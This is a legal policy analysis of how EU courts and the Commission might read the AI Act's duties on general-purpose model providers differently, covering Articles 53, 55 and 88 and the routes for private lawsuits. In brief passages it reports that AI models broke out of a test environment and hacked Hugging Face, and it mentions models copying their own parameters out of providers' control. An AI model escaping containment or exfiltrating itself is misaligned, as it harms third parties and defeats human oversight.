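# When courts and regulators read the same duties on general-purpose AI models differently

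## The duties on general-purpose AI models and who interprets them

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Its Chapter V places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of these models. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission alone supervises these providers, through its AI Office. But judges in the 27 member states also apply EU law, and a judge who hears a private lawsuit over one of the duties may interpret that duty differently from the Commission.

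Suppose that a provider publishes the summary of training content that the Act requires. The AI Office finds it detailed enough and takes no action. A newspaper publisher then sues in Munich, arguing that the summary is too vague to show whether its articles were used to train the model. The judge agrees and bars the provider from offering the model in Germany until it publishes a fuller summary. The provider has satisfied the only authority that can fine it under Chapter V, but is still in breach of the law as a German court reads it. This example assumes that a German court could hear such a claim, which is a separate question, but the duties are worded loosely enough to allow both readings.

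### What the duties require

Even deciding which models fall under Chapter V takes judgment. The Act defines them by "significant generality" and competence across a wide range of tasks, but sets no number for either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not covered even at 10²⁴ operations. The legislature itself set the higher threshold for systemic risk, the large-scale risk that the Act attributes to the most capable models. Article 51 contains a presumption that applies above 10²⁵ operations. A court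 has to start from that statutory threshold, but it could set aside the Commission's threshold of 10²³.

Article 53 applies to every provider and contains four duties. As the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
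- give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own AI systems;
- put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs, the reservations that rightholders make against text and data mining of their works;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information and the model carries no systemic risk.

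Article 55 adds four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks.

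The documentation duty is the most closely specified of the eight, because an annex to the Act lists the minimum contents. The others rest on words like these:

| Duty | Open words | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Information for system builders | "good understanding" | How much a customer must learn about the model's limits |
| Copyright policy | "state-of-the-art technologies" | Which forms of opt-out a provider must be able to detect |
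| Training summary | "sufficiently detailed" | Detailed enough for whom, and for what use |
| Model evaluation | "reflecting the state of the art" | Which tests count, in a field where they change every few months |
| Risk mitigation | "assess and mitigate" | How much risk may remain |
| Incident reports | "without undue delay" | How long a provider may investigate before it reports |
| Security | "adequate level" | Adequate against which attackers |

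Risk mitigation is probably the widest of these. Article 55 doesn't say how far a provider must reduce risk, so a judge would have to choose a standard: what is technically possible, what competitors do, or what a careful company would do at reasonable cost. The article also covers risks that stem from a model's "development", but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. This mismatch bears on the Commission's reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their testing.

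The Commission's guidelines fill a gap in the duty to report serious incidents. The Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and the guidelines apply that definition to models. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control. This reading is sensible, since the security duty would mean little if a provider could keep the theft of its model secret. But it goes further than the Act's definition, and a court could decline to follow it.

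### Who interprets them

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" (RGPD, *Article 88*). It does not mention interpretation or lawsuits. But an authority has to interpret a rule before it can enforce it, so in practice the Commission will often be the first to decide what the duties mean.

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. The guidelines set out how the Commission itself will enforce the Act. They cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws such as those on liability.

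Article 111 of the Act, for example, requires providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to take "the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission, providers do not have to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where that is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify the omission. This assurance is valuable to companies with older models, but Article 111 contains no such exception, and a rightholder could ask a judge to read it without one.

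Providers can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. Only harmonised European standards can give a provider a presumption of conformity, which means that it counts as compliant to the extent that the standards cover its duties. Signing the Code does not create this presumption, so a judge still has to decide whether the signature is enough evidence of compliance.

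The legislature has since made the Code's weak legal status more explicit. Originally the Commission could approve a code by a formal implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, removed that power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, which could itself lead to legal disputes.

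National courts interpret the AI Act because an EU regulation is directly part of the law in every member state. A judge deciding a case under it must work out what it means, whether or not the Commission has published a view. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, describes three outside routes to Commission action against a model provider: requests from national market surveillance authorities, complaints from downstream companies that build on the model, and alerts from a panel of scientific experts. It thinks private persons may also be able to complain through a national authority, but notes that this reading is unconfirmed. Publishers and competitors therefore have no clear route to the Commission's AI Office, which gives them more reason than others to sue, if the courts will hear them.

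The Court of Justice can settle the meaning of a duty in two ways, one of which is to review the Commission's decisions. Under recital 169 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties. This helps a provider that disputes a fine, but it does little in the Munich example, where the AI Office was content with the summary and adopted no decision that anyone could challenge.

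A national court that is unsure what a provision of EU law means can pause its case and put a question to the Court of Justice, a procedure called a preliminary reference. A court whose judgment cannot be appealed must generally do so, unless the Court of Justice has already settled the point or the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. The Court of Justice interprets the provision, and the national judge applies that interpretation to the facts. The interpretation then binds courts in all member states. The procedure is the EU's main safeguard against national courts reading the same law differently, but it has two weaknesses here. It commonly takes more than a year, which is a long time in the life of an AI model, and it starts only when a national judge decides to ask. The Commission can submit its views once a question is before the Court, but it cannot refer the question itself.

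It is uncertain whether any court has ruled directly on Article 53 or Article 55. The Commission's announcement of enforcement in August 2026 mentions no such ruling, and neither does a survey of the new powers that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) published that month. But both focus on the regulator, so they could have omitted a national court's judgment.

### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

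The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that date. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, though it stressed in its guidelines that they were already law in the meantime. So for that year, only national courts could have enforced the duties, if they can do so at all.

Since August 2026 the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

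The AI Office plans to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and to reserve formal powers, such as fines, for cases where dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help desk for the Act. This approach suits a new and technical field, but it also means that the Commission will develop much of its working interpretation in confidential exchanges that national judges cannot read. Some disagreements between court and regulator may arise simply because the court never learned what the regulator had accepted, or why.

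The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days before these powers took effect (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems but left Articles 53, 55, 88 and 101 unchanged. Its changes to the AI Office's powers concern AI systems. The AI Office already monitored systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. It now has exclusive competence over those systems and over systems whose underlying model was made by another company in the same corporate group, with exceptions in areas such as regulated products, law enforcement and the administration of justice. This competence also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

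For all these systems, the AI Office can now inspect business premises, copy and seal records, make a company's commitments legally binding and impose daily penalty payments. It must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches. For the duties on models, the Commission keeps the powers it had under the original Act.

Under the European Parliament and Council's text, where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the AI Office's file, and only the Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the decision to inspect. The legislature expressly limited national courts on this point, but Article 88 contains no comparable sentence about private lawsuits over Chapter V.

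### Three kinds of divergence

Divergence here means that two bodies give the same legal duty different meanings. Two courts can reach opposite results without diverging. For example, they may agree that a "sufficiently detailed" summary must name the main datasets, but rule differently because one provider named them and the other did not.

In the Munich example, the provider followed the Commission's reading and lost because the court applied a stricter one. A reference to the Court of Justice could resolve the conflict. Without a reference, the provider has to meet the court's reading in Germany, whatever the AI Office thinks, or stop offering the model there.

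Courts can also disagree with each other. A judge in Madrid might find the same summary adequate, and the provider would then face two interpretations of the same phrase even if the Commission had expressed no view. Giving the Commission exclusive enforcement powers does not prevent this, because neither court is enforcing on the Commission's behalf.

Regulators have less room to disagree about Articles 53 and 55, since only one of them enforces those articles. National authorities may still have to interpret the duties when they investigate something else. For example, an authority investigating a recruitment tool that a small company built on someone else's model may have to form a view on whether the model's provider gave that company a "good understanding" of the model's limits, and its view may differ from the AI Office's. A data protection authority that forbids a training practice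 under privacy law is applying a different duty, so its order may conflict with what the AI Office accepts without the two disagreeing about Article 53. Two data protection authorities can, however, disagree about privacy law.

National supervision was also slow to develop. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin counted eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points. In recital 4 of the Omnibus, the legislature calls on the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations" when they supervise and enforce sectoral and national laws, but does not mention courts.

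## Three views on who should interpret the duties

Article 88 does not settle what should happen when a national court and the Commission read the same duty differently. Some people would leave interpretation to the Commission alone. Others want national courts to interpret the duties independently, as they do with most EU law. A compromise would let courts hear lawsuits but require them to follow the Commission's decisions and wait for pending ones. Supporters of all three views accept that the Court of Justice has the last word, so they disagree about who should interpret the duties until it rules.

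Few writers have directly addressed who should interpret the duties on general-purpose models. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, studied enforcement of the Act at length but left out lawsuits because private enforcement "requires a separate analysis". Many of the arguments below therefore come from related debates about AI systems, online platforms and American regulators, and some apply to general-purpose models better than others.

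### The Commission alone

The official reason for central supervision is expertise. According to recital 162 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 162*, the Commission should hold the powers over model providers to "make best use of the centralised Union expertise and synergies". The Commission has more technical staff than any court. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Over 40 of them work in a safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Office can also consult the scientific panel, whose members must have up-to-date expertise and keep what they learn confidential (European Commission's *Recital 151*).

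Expertise matters most for Article 55. Suppose a court has to decide whether a provider's tests for cyber offence reflect "the state of the art". The AI Office can compare the tests that several providers run, but a judge sees one provider's evidence, usually with an expert on each side, and may never hear another such case. Legal training could also lead the judge to read the phrase differently. Micklitz and Sartor describe an established legal ranking of three standards, in which the "generally acknowledged state of the art" is the least demanding. A judge with that ranking in mind might accept an older, widely used test where an engineer at the AI Office would expect the newest one.

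The Commission also has better access to evidence, at least in theory. It can demand documents, evaluate models and bring in independent experts (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164*). Some of this evidence is dangerous to share. The parties to a lawsuit normally see the evidence, so a competitor suing a provider could obtain records of how the provider's model helped testers plan a biological attack. Courts can restrict access to secrets, but each country has its own procedure. The Commission published a single draft procedure in March 2026, which combines broad powers of access with tightly structured rights of defence, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

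The Commission's access to models has been patchy. The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) describes how the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. This was before August 2026, when the Commission could not yet compel anyone to cooperate. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Written answers to these requests still give the Office much less than access to a model would.

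The single market is another reason to have one interpreter. The warning against "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" in recital 4 of the Digital Omnibus covers only regulators, but the same reasoning easily extends to courts. In recital 3 the European Parliament and Council also call for "uniform application" of the rules. A provider usually trains one model for the whole Union, and it would be very expensive to train separate versions for Germany and Spain because their judges disagree about opt-outs. Researchers cited by Marcelin already expect uneven enforcement of the Act because national authorities enforce most of it, with the duties on models as the main exception. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* interviewed people from companies and civil society organisations, some of whom welcomed EU-wide regulation in place of national approaches.

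Lawyers who advise companies also worry about forum shopping, where a claimant sues in whichever country has the most favourable courts. In *Decoding Europe's Digital Regulatory Framework* (2026), the law firm De Brauw warns that private enforcement "can undermine the European Commission's efforts to harmonise, and normalise forum shopping". The warning is about EU digital law in general, and its main example is the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. A platform could face a lawsuit in a national court while it is still discussing compliance with the Commission. This would be an even bigger problem for model providers, because the AI Office intends to rely on dialogue first. A provider that expects a lawsuit might tell the Office less, in case the claimant later obtains what it disclosed.

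Vague duties make these problems worse. Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, argues that companies may give up lawful products if they cannot tell what the law requires and face claims from both authorities and private parties. He considers this especially likely under the EU's digital laws, which are new and chronically uncertain. Companies may also settle cases they would have won. Project DISCO, a blog of the technology industry association CCIA, made this point about American antitrust law, where a single defeat can be catastrophic. Damages in Europe are usually lower, but a court order that takes a model off a national market could frighten a provider just as much. A settlement also leaves the duty as unclear as before.

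### Courts as independent interpreters

The first argument for independent courts is that the regulator is small. The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web, and has to cover every major developer and four kinds of large-scale risk. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem "aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". One of them, Axel Voss, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer also compared the Office's budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK's AI institute started with.

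In response, the Commission planned to hire another 53 people for the AI Office (MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*), but they were also meant to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing new AI products.

Claimants can supply some of what the regulator lacks, although judges can't make up for a shortage of engineers. Alongside his warnings, Sierek notes that lawsuits draw on private money and knowledge from outside government, and that they produce more rulings, which can make the law clearer. American legislators have relied on these advantages for decades. *Public-Private Co-Enforcement Litigation* explains that they wrote financial incentives for private lawsuits into laws on discrimination, consumer protection and the environment to supplement agencies with limited resources.

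Opt-outs show how private enforcement could work. In Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, Nordemann and Rasouli find it hard to imagine authorities tracking every rightholder's reservation and punishing every relevant violation. They add that "the bottleneck of official sanctioning remains" even if people complain. A newspaper knows which opt-out it published and can check its server logs to see whose crawler ignored it. The argument for private enforcement is much weaker for Article 55. Hardly anyone outside a provider knows how well it assessed the risk of biological misuse, so a private claimant would depend on leaks, published reports or the AI Office's own findings. Sierek's examples of provisions that call for private damages claims include Article 53 but not Article 55.

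Consumer groups share the concern about capacity. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, wrote that "One bottleneck should not replace another" in response to the plan to give the AI Office more power over AI systems (*Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It still welcomed a stronger Office, if it had safeguards and enough resources. BEUC also wanted national authorities to keep a direct role, since consumers often turn to them first. It defended public registration of AI systems partly because consumer groups need the information for collective lawsuits. It did not ask for courts to interpret the duties on models independently.

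Political pressure on the Commission is another concern because, unlike a judge, it has trade negotiations and industrial policy to protect. In EDRi's open letter, *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure*, 52 organisations and individual experts objected to "growing pressure to suspend or delay" the Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed implementation, and that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. This evidence concerns the pace of enforcement and does not establish that the Commission has read any particular duty more leniently to please a government or a company.

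A regulator's closeness to politics also has advantages. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, a study of American agencies, argues that public enforcement brings greater political accountability and more coherent policy. The European Parliament can question a commissioner about how the AI Office reads a duty, but it cannot question a judge in Munich about a ruling. The study recommends combining public and private enforcement, partly because this lowers the risk that politicians or interest groups will capture the regulator.

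The Commission's fines do not compensate anyone. The Act gives people a right to complain and a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but does not guarantee them compensation for harm (*The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, 2025). The complaint channels do not make up for this. One is only for companies that build on a model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The other is open to everyone, but covers only AI systems for which the AI Office has exclusive responsibility (CADE, *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*). Neither covers a novelist's complaint that a provider ignored their opt-out.

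If the training took place in the EU, the novelist could sue under copyright law instead, which doesn't require a judge to interpret the AI Act. But according to Nordemann and Rasouli, recital 106 of the Act extends the duty to respect opt-outs to training anywhere in the world, including places that EU copyright law does not reach. Other victims face legal gaps too. New EU product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026, but the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in October 2025. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament now want to add liability provisions.

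Finally, a second interpreter can expose the first one's mistakes. In *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* (2016), the American law professor Zachary Clopton draws on engineering, where a backup component keeps a system running if another fails. He argues that overlapping public and private enforcement can catch missed cases and bring in new information, as long as the enforcers are different enough from each other. But he warns that duplicate lawsuits can cancel out these gains, and says courts should offset damages so that a company does not pay twice for the same harm.

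Other scholars have found similar benefits where regulators overlap. Baker (2013), in *Antitrust Enforcement And Sectoral Regulation*, uses American communications cases to argue that competition is better protected when competition agencies share jurisdiction with the sector's regulator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the AI Act with "structural redundancy", because other authorities may compensate if one national authority fails. That holds for AI systems, but the duties on models have only one enforcer. Private lawsuits would be the only backup, and a less expert one than the agencies in Baker's cases.

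Private lawsuits matter most as a backup when the Commission is too lenient, because a provider can challenge a fine but a publisher may have no decision to challenge. Without these lawsuits, the Court of Justice would hear mainly from providers that want the duties read more narrowly. A lawsuit can bring it the argument for a broader reading, but only if the national judge refers the question. Otherwise, there may just be two conflicting readings and no way to tell which is right.

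### Courts that follow the Commission's decisions

Under the compromise, a publisher could still sue in Munich, but the judge could not contradict a Commission decision about the same training summary and would normally pause the case if the Commission had opened proceedings. EU competition law has worked this way since the *Masterfoods* judgment of 2000. A judge who thought the Commission was wrong could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

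This way, a publisher could still recover its losses, and a provider would not have to choose between a Commission decision and a conflicting court order. Claimants may even do better than on their own. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* describes an American case in which investors' lawsuit had failed at an early stage before the securities regulator investigated the company. The investors used the regulator's findings to revive their lawsuit and settled for $434 million, nearly fifty times the regulator's penalty. This division of labour, in which the regulator uses its powers to find evidence and the lawsuit compensates people for their losses, looks especially useful for Article 55, where outsiders know so little. But the Regulatory Review also notes that the timing of such lawsuits often depends on luck, such as whether new facts surface before a deadline.

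The idea of coordinating lawsuits with a regulator has a longer history in the United States. Engstrom, in *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013), treats exclusive regulation and unrestricted private lawsuits as two ends of a range, with many designs in between. For example, a regulator could decide whether private parties may sue at all, or review lawsuits one by one, "blocking bad cases, aiding good ones". The European compromise is milder, because nobody needs the Commission's permission to sue, but Engstrom's doubts still apply. An agency may lack the capacity to judge a case's merits, or may put political rewards first. Private lawsuits also exist partly to counter regulators captured by the industries they oversee, and giving such a regulator control over the lawsuits could defeat that purpose.

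The compromise also depends on the Commission making formal decisions. If the AI Office resolves most problems through informal dialogue, judges will have few decisions to follow and few proceedings to wait for. The court in the Munich example would then be as free as if it had no duty to defer to the Commission. Making guidelines or informal assurances binding on courts as well could fix this, but the Commission would effectively become the only interpreter, and a claimant could lose because of a private conversation between the AI Office and the provider.

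Waiting also has disadvantages. A two-year pause could outlast the model in dispute, and any pause benefits whichever side prefers the status quo, usually the provider. A time limit would help, as would temporary court orders protecting the claimant. The AI Office could also publish short reasoned decisions when it closes a case, so that judges know what it accepted and why. All this takes staff, so the compromise is limited by the same staff shortage that makes people want private lawsuits.

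### The questions that divide them

Four questions separate these positions. The table lists findings that would favour each one.

| Question | The Commission alone | Independent courts | Courts that follow the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| May national courts rule on the duties at all? | Article 88 rules out private lawsuits | Private parties can sue, and courts owe the Commission no deference | Private parties can sue, but courts must avoid conflict with the Commission |
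| Do different readings converge, and how fast? | Courts seldom refer questions, or answers come after the model is obsolete | Courts refer questions early and apply the answers | Most conflicts arise where the Commission has already decided or opened a case |
| What do developers do meanwhile? | They delay or withdraw models because rulings conflict | They improve compliance across the EU after losing in one country | They hold back mainly while a lawsuit and a Commission case run in parallel |
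| Does safety suffer? | Providers test less or disclose less for fear of lawsuits | Lawsuits uncover risks that the AI Office missed | Lawsuits improve safety mainly when they build on the AI Office's findings |

The legal question comes first, since policy arguments cannot give a court a power that the Act denies it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) treats it as straightforward that individuals may rely on the Act directly in ordinary national courts. Sierek is more careful and would examine each provision separately. On his approach, a rightholder might be able to sue over opt-outs even if nobody could sue over risk mitigation, and the best arrangement could differ by duty.

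Competition law is the closest comparison for judging convergence, because courts and the Commission both apply its rules. Data protection offers more examples of disagreement, but mostly between regulators. The speed of convergence matters as much as the final result. A reading that becomes uniform after four years may be good enough for a rule on training summaries, which change slowly, but it would be of little use for a rule on safety tests that developers replace every few months.

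Developers' conduct is harder to interpret. Suppose a provider responds to a strict German ruling by publishing a fuller summary everywhere. The EU then has one standard again, but the court the claimant picked has set it. Supporters of independent courts would call this better compliance, and their opponents would call it a reward for forum shopping. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether the fuller summary helped rightholders and how much it cost.

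Safety is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the accidents that good rules prevent, but one case does show who had information about an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had direct evidence of the attack on its own systems, while Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". If such victims regularly hold evidence that the AI Office lacks, private lawsuits could improve safety. But if they would give the AI Office that evidence anyway, a better reporting channel might achieve the same without courts also interpreting the duties.

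## Whether a national court can rule on these duties

National courts can probably rule on at least some of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, although the Court of Justice has not confirmed this. The Act does not expressly bar private lawsuits over these duties, but it does not create a right to bring them either. Anyone who wants to sue therefore has to base the claim on another law, such as German tort law, and persuade a judge that Article 88 does not prevent it.

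### The argument from Article 88

The argument against letting national courts rule on these duties starts with the word "enforce". In ordinary legal language, a court that bans a model because its provider broke Article 53 is enforcing Article 53, which is why lawyers call such lawsuits private enforcement. If the Commission's power to enforce Chapter V is exclusive, nobody else may enforce it, including national courts. The European Parliament and Council used even broader wording in recital 31 of the Digital Omnibus, where they wrote that the Commission has "exclusive competence as regards general-purpose AI models".

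Peukert (2024), in *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence*, also argues from the right to complain. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, and he thinks recital 170 suggests that private parties have no other remedy. He sees the Act as a different kind of law from copyright, which lets owners decide who may use a work and gives them a claim whenever someone uses it without permission. The Act instead imposes general duties in the public interest, and a provider breaches them only if its procedures as a whole are inadequate.

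The wording of Article 85 gives this argument little support. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the provision begins "Without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies", so it is unlikely to abolish those remedies. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by the use of AI systems. The recital doesn't mention models, so it doesn't clearly establish that remedies exist under Chapter V, but it can hardly exclude them either.

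The Commission's practice also weakens Peukert's argument, because its complaint form for Article 85 excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 (the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*). If complaints had replaced lawsuits, a publisher could not sue over these breaches, and the Commission would not accept its complaint either. The legislature may have wanted to let only companies that build on a model complain, but a court would expect it to have said so more clearly.

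On the rival reading, "exclusive" applies only among administrative authorities. Article 88 belongs to a section on supervising and investigating providers. It entrusts this work to the AI Office, and its second paragraph explains how national market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to act (Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). On this reading, the article stops an Irish or German regulator from opening its own case against a provider. It does not stop a civil judge from deciding a dispute between two parties, because that is not supervision. The legislature also limited national judges expressly in the rules on the AI Office's inspections, but not in Article 88.

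The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, supports this reading. Article 56 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the extra duties on the largest platforms, the same words as in Article 88 of the AI Act. Yet Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation from platforms that break their obligations, so those words alone can't exclude courts. However, the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 54, so defenders of exclusivity can treat Article 54 as an exception that the legislature chose not to repeat.

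A Dutch court has already applied one of the DSA duties reserved to the Commission. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to a personalised feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found breaches of Article 27 and Article 38, which is one of the extra duties on the largest platforms, and ordered Meta to preserve users' choices, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). Meta objected that the matter belonged to the Commission and European regulators, "not for courts in individual countries". Fabbri considers this objection legally unsound. Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom also rejected it, arguing in an interview that courts and the Commission have parallel powers and that neither takes precedence (Jahangir, 2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private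 DSA Enforcement*). The right to compensation does not explain the ruling, because Bits of Freedom asked for an order, not money.

This precedent shows that a national court was willing to act, but it leaves open whether the Commission's exclusive powers should have stopped it. According to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a chronological feed* (Golunova, 2025), the order rests mainly on Article 27, which applies to online platforms generally, and on the ban on manipulative design. Meta withdrew its more fundamental objections on appeal, so the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) deals mostly with urgency and penalties. Meta has said it will contest the breach in full proceedings, and it has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds.

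Article 110 of the AI Act carries more weight. It adds the whole Act, including Chapter V, to the list of laws that consumer groups can enforce through collective lawsuits. The legislature therefore expected courts to hear lawsuits over breaches of the Act. Together with the wording of Article 85, this makes the narrower reading of Article 88 the better one.

### Four routes into court

A claimant still needs a legal basis for the lawsuit. German law offers two, and two EU directives offer others, which take effect only through national laws.

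| Route | Who may sue | What they must show | Remedy | Duties that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code | People whom the duty protects | Breach of a duty that protects individuals; for damages, also fault and loss | Injunction, damages | Copyright policy, training summary, information for system builders |
| Section 3a of the German Act Against Unfair Competition (UWG) | Competitors and certain associations | Breach of a rule on market conduct, with a noticeable effect on others in the market | Injunction; damages for competitors | Copyright policy, training summary |
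| Representative Actions Directive | Consumer bodies with official status | Breach that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests | Injunction; redress where other law provides it | Risk mitigation, possibly security |
| Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals | Damage, a defect and a causal link | Compensation | Risk mitigation, security |

No route fits the duty to keep technical documentation well, since only authorities can ask to see it.

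### German tort law

Under section 823(2), a person who breaks a "protective law" is liable to the people that law protects. Rules of public law can qualify. Nordemann and Rasouli explain in their articles for Wolters Kluwer that the German Federal Court of Justice asks whether a rule aims, at least in part, to protect individuals against harm to a specific legal interest. Liability must also fit the wider legal system. When the rule comes from the EU, German judges must take account of what the Court of Justice has said about individual protection.

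In *Muñoz* (2002), a Spanish fruit company sued a British competitor in an English court for selling grapes under names that broke EU quality standards. National inspectors were responsible for checking compliance with those standards. The Court of Justice held that a competitor must also be able to enforce them in civil proceedings, because such lawsuits supplement the inspectors' work and make the rules more effective.

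This reasoning suits opt-outs because regulators cannot track them all. But an extra enforcer makes almost any rule more effective, so if effectiveness were enough, private parties could sue to enforce nearly every EU duty. *Muñoz* also did not involve a provision like Article 88, which gives one authority exclusive powers.

In *QB v Mercedes-Benz* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the EU's vehicle approval rules protect a car buyer's financial interests as well as the public. The claimant had bought a used diesel car with software that reduced exhaust cleaning at certain temperatures, and German courts had held that the rules protected only the public. The Court reasoned that a manufacturer must supply a certificate stating that each car complies with the rules, which creates a direct link with the buyer. Member states therefore had to let buyers claim compensation if an illegal device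 caused them loss. Three months later, the German Federal Court of Justice changed its case law.

*QB* shows that a system of public approval can also protect individuals. A direct link is harder to identify for an AI model, because a provider that copies a newspaper's articles gives the newspaper no certificate. Nordemann and Rasouli argue that ignoring a newspaper's opt-out creates the link. That goes too far, because almost any breach that harms someone would then create one. Their argument about the training summary is better, because the provider publishes the summary for others to use, and under recital 107 it should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights.

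Companies that build on a model may have an even better claim, although Nordemann and Rasouli do not discuss them. Article 53 requires the provider to give them information, so the protected group is clear from the duty. These companies may have difficulty finding the right court, however. The DSA Newsletter notes that business users can struggle to establish jurisdiction when they sue platforms under a contract. For this reason, the Regional Court of Berlin rejected a case brought by the campaign group HateAid.

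Damages are unlikely to be the main reason to take this route. In a copyright case, a German court can calculate damages from a notional licence fee or from the infringer's profits. According to Nordemann and Rasouli, neither method is available for a breach of the AI Act, so claimants would have to prove their actual loss. Peukert's point about general duties also applies, because a novelist would have to show that a poor copyright policy caused a specific loss. An injunction against offering the model would be more useful, but the claim ends once the provider removes the novelist's work from the training data, as far as possible, or publishes the missing summary.

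### German unfair competition law

Under Section 3a of the UWG, breaching a legal rule is unfair competition if the rule is meant at least partly to regulate market conduct in the interests of market participants. The breach must also have a noticeable effect on consumers, competitors or others in the market. A competitor can sue even if the rule mainly protects others, such as consumers.

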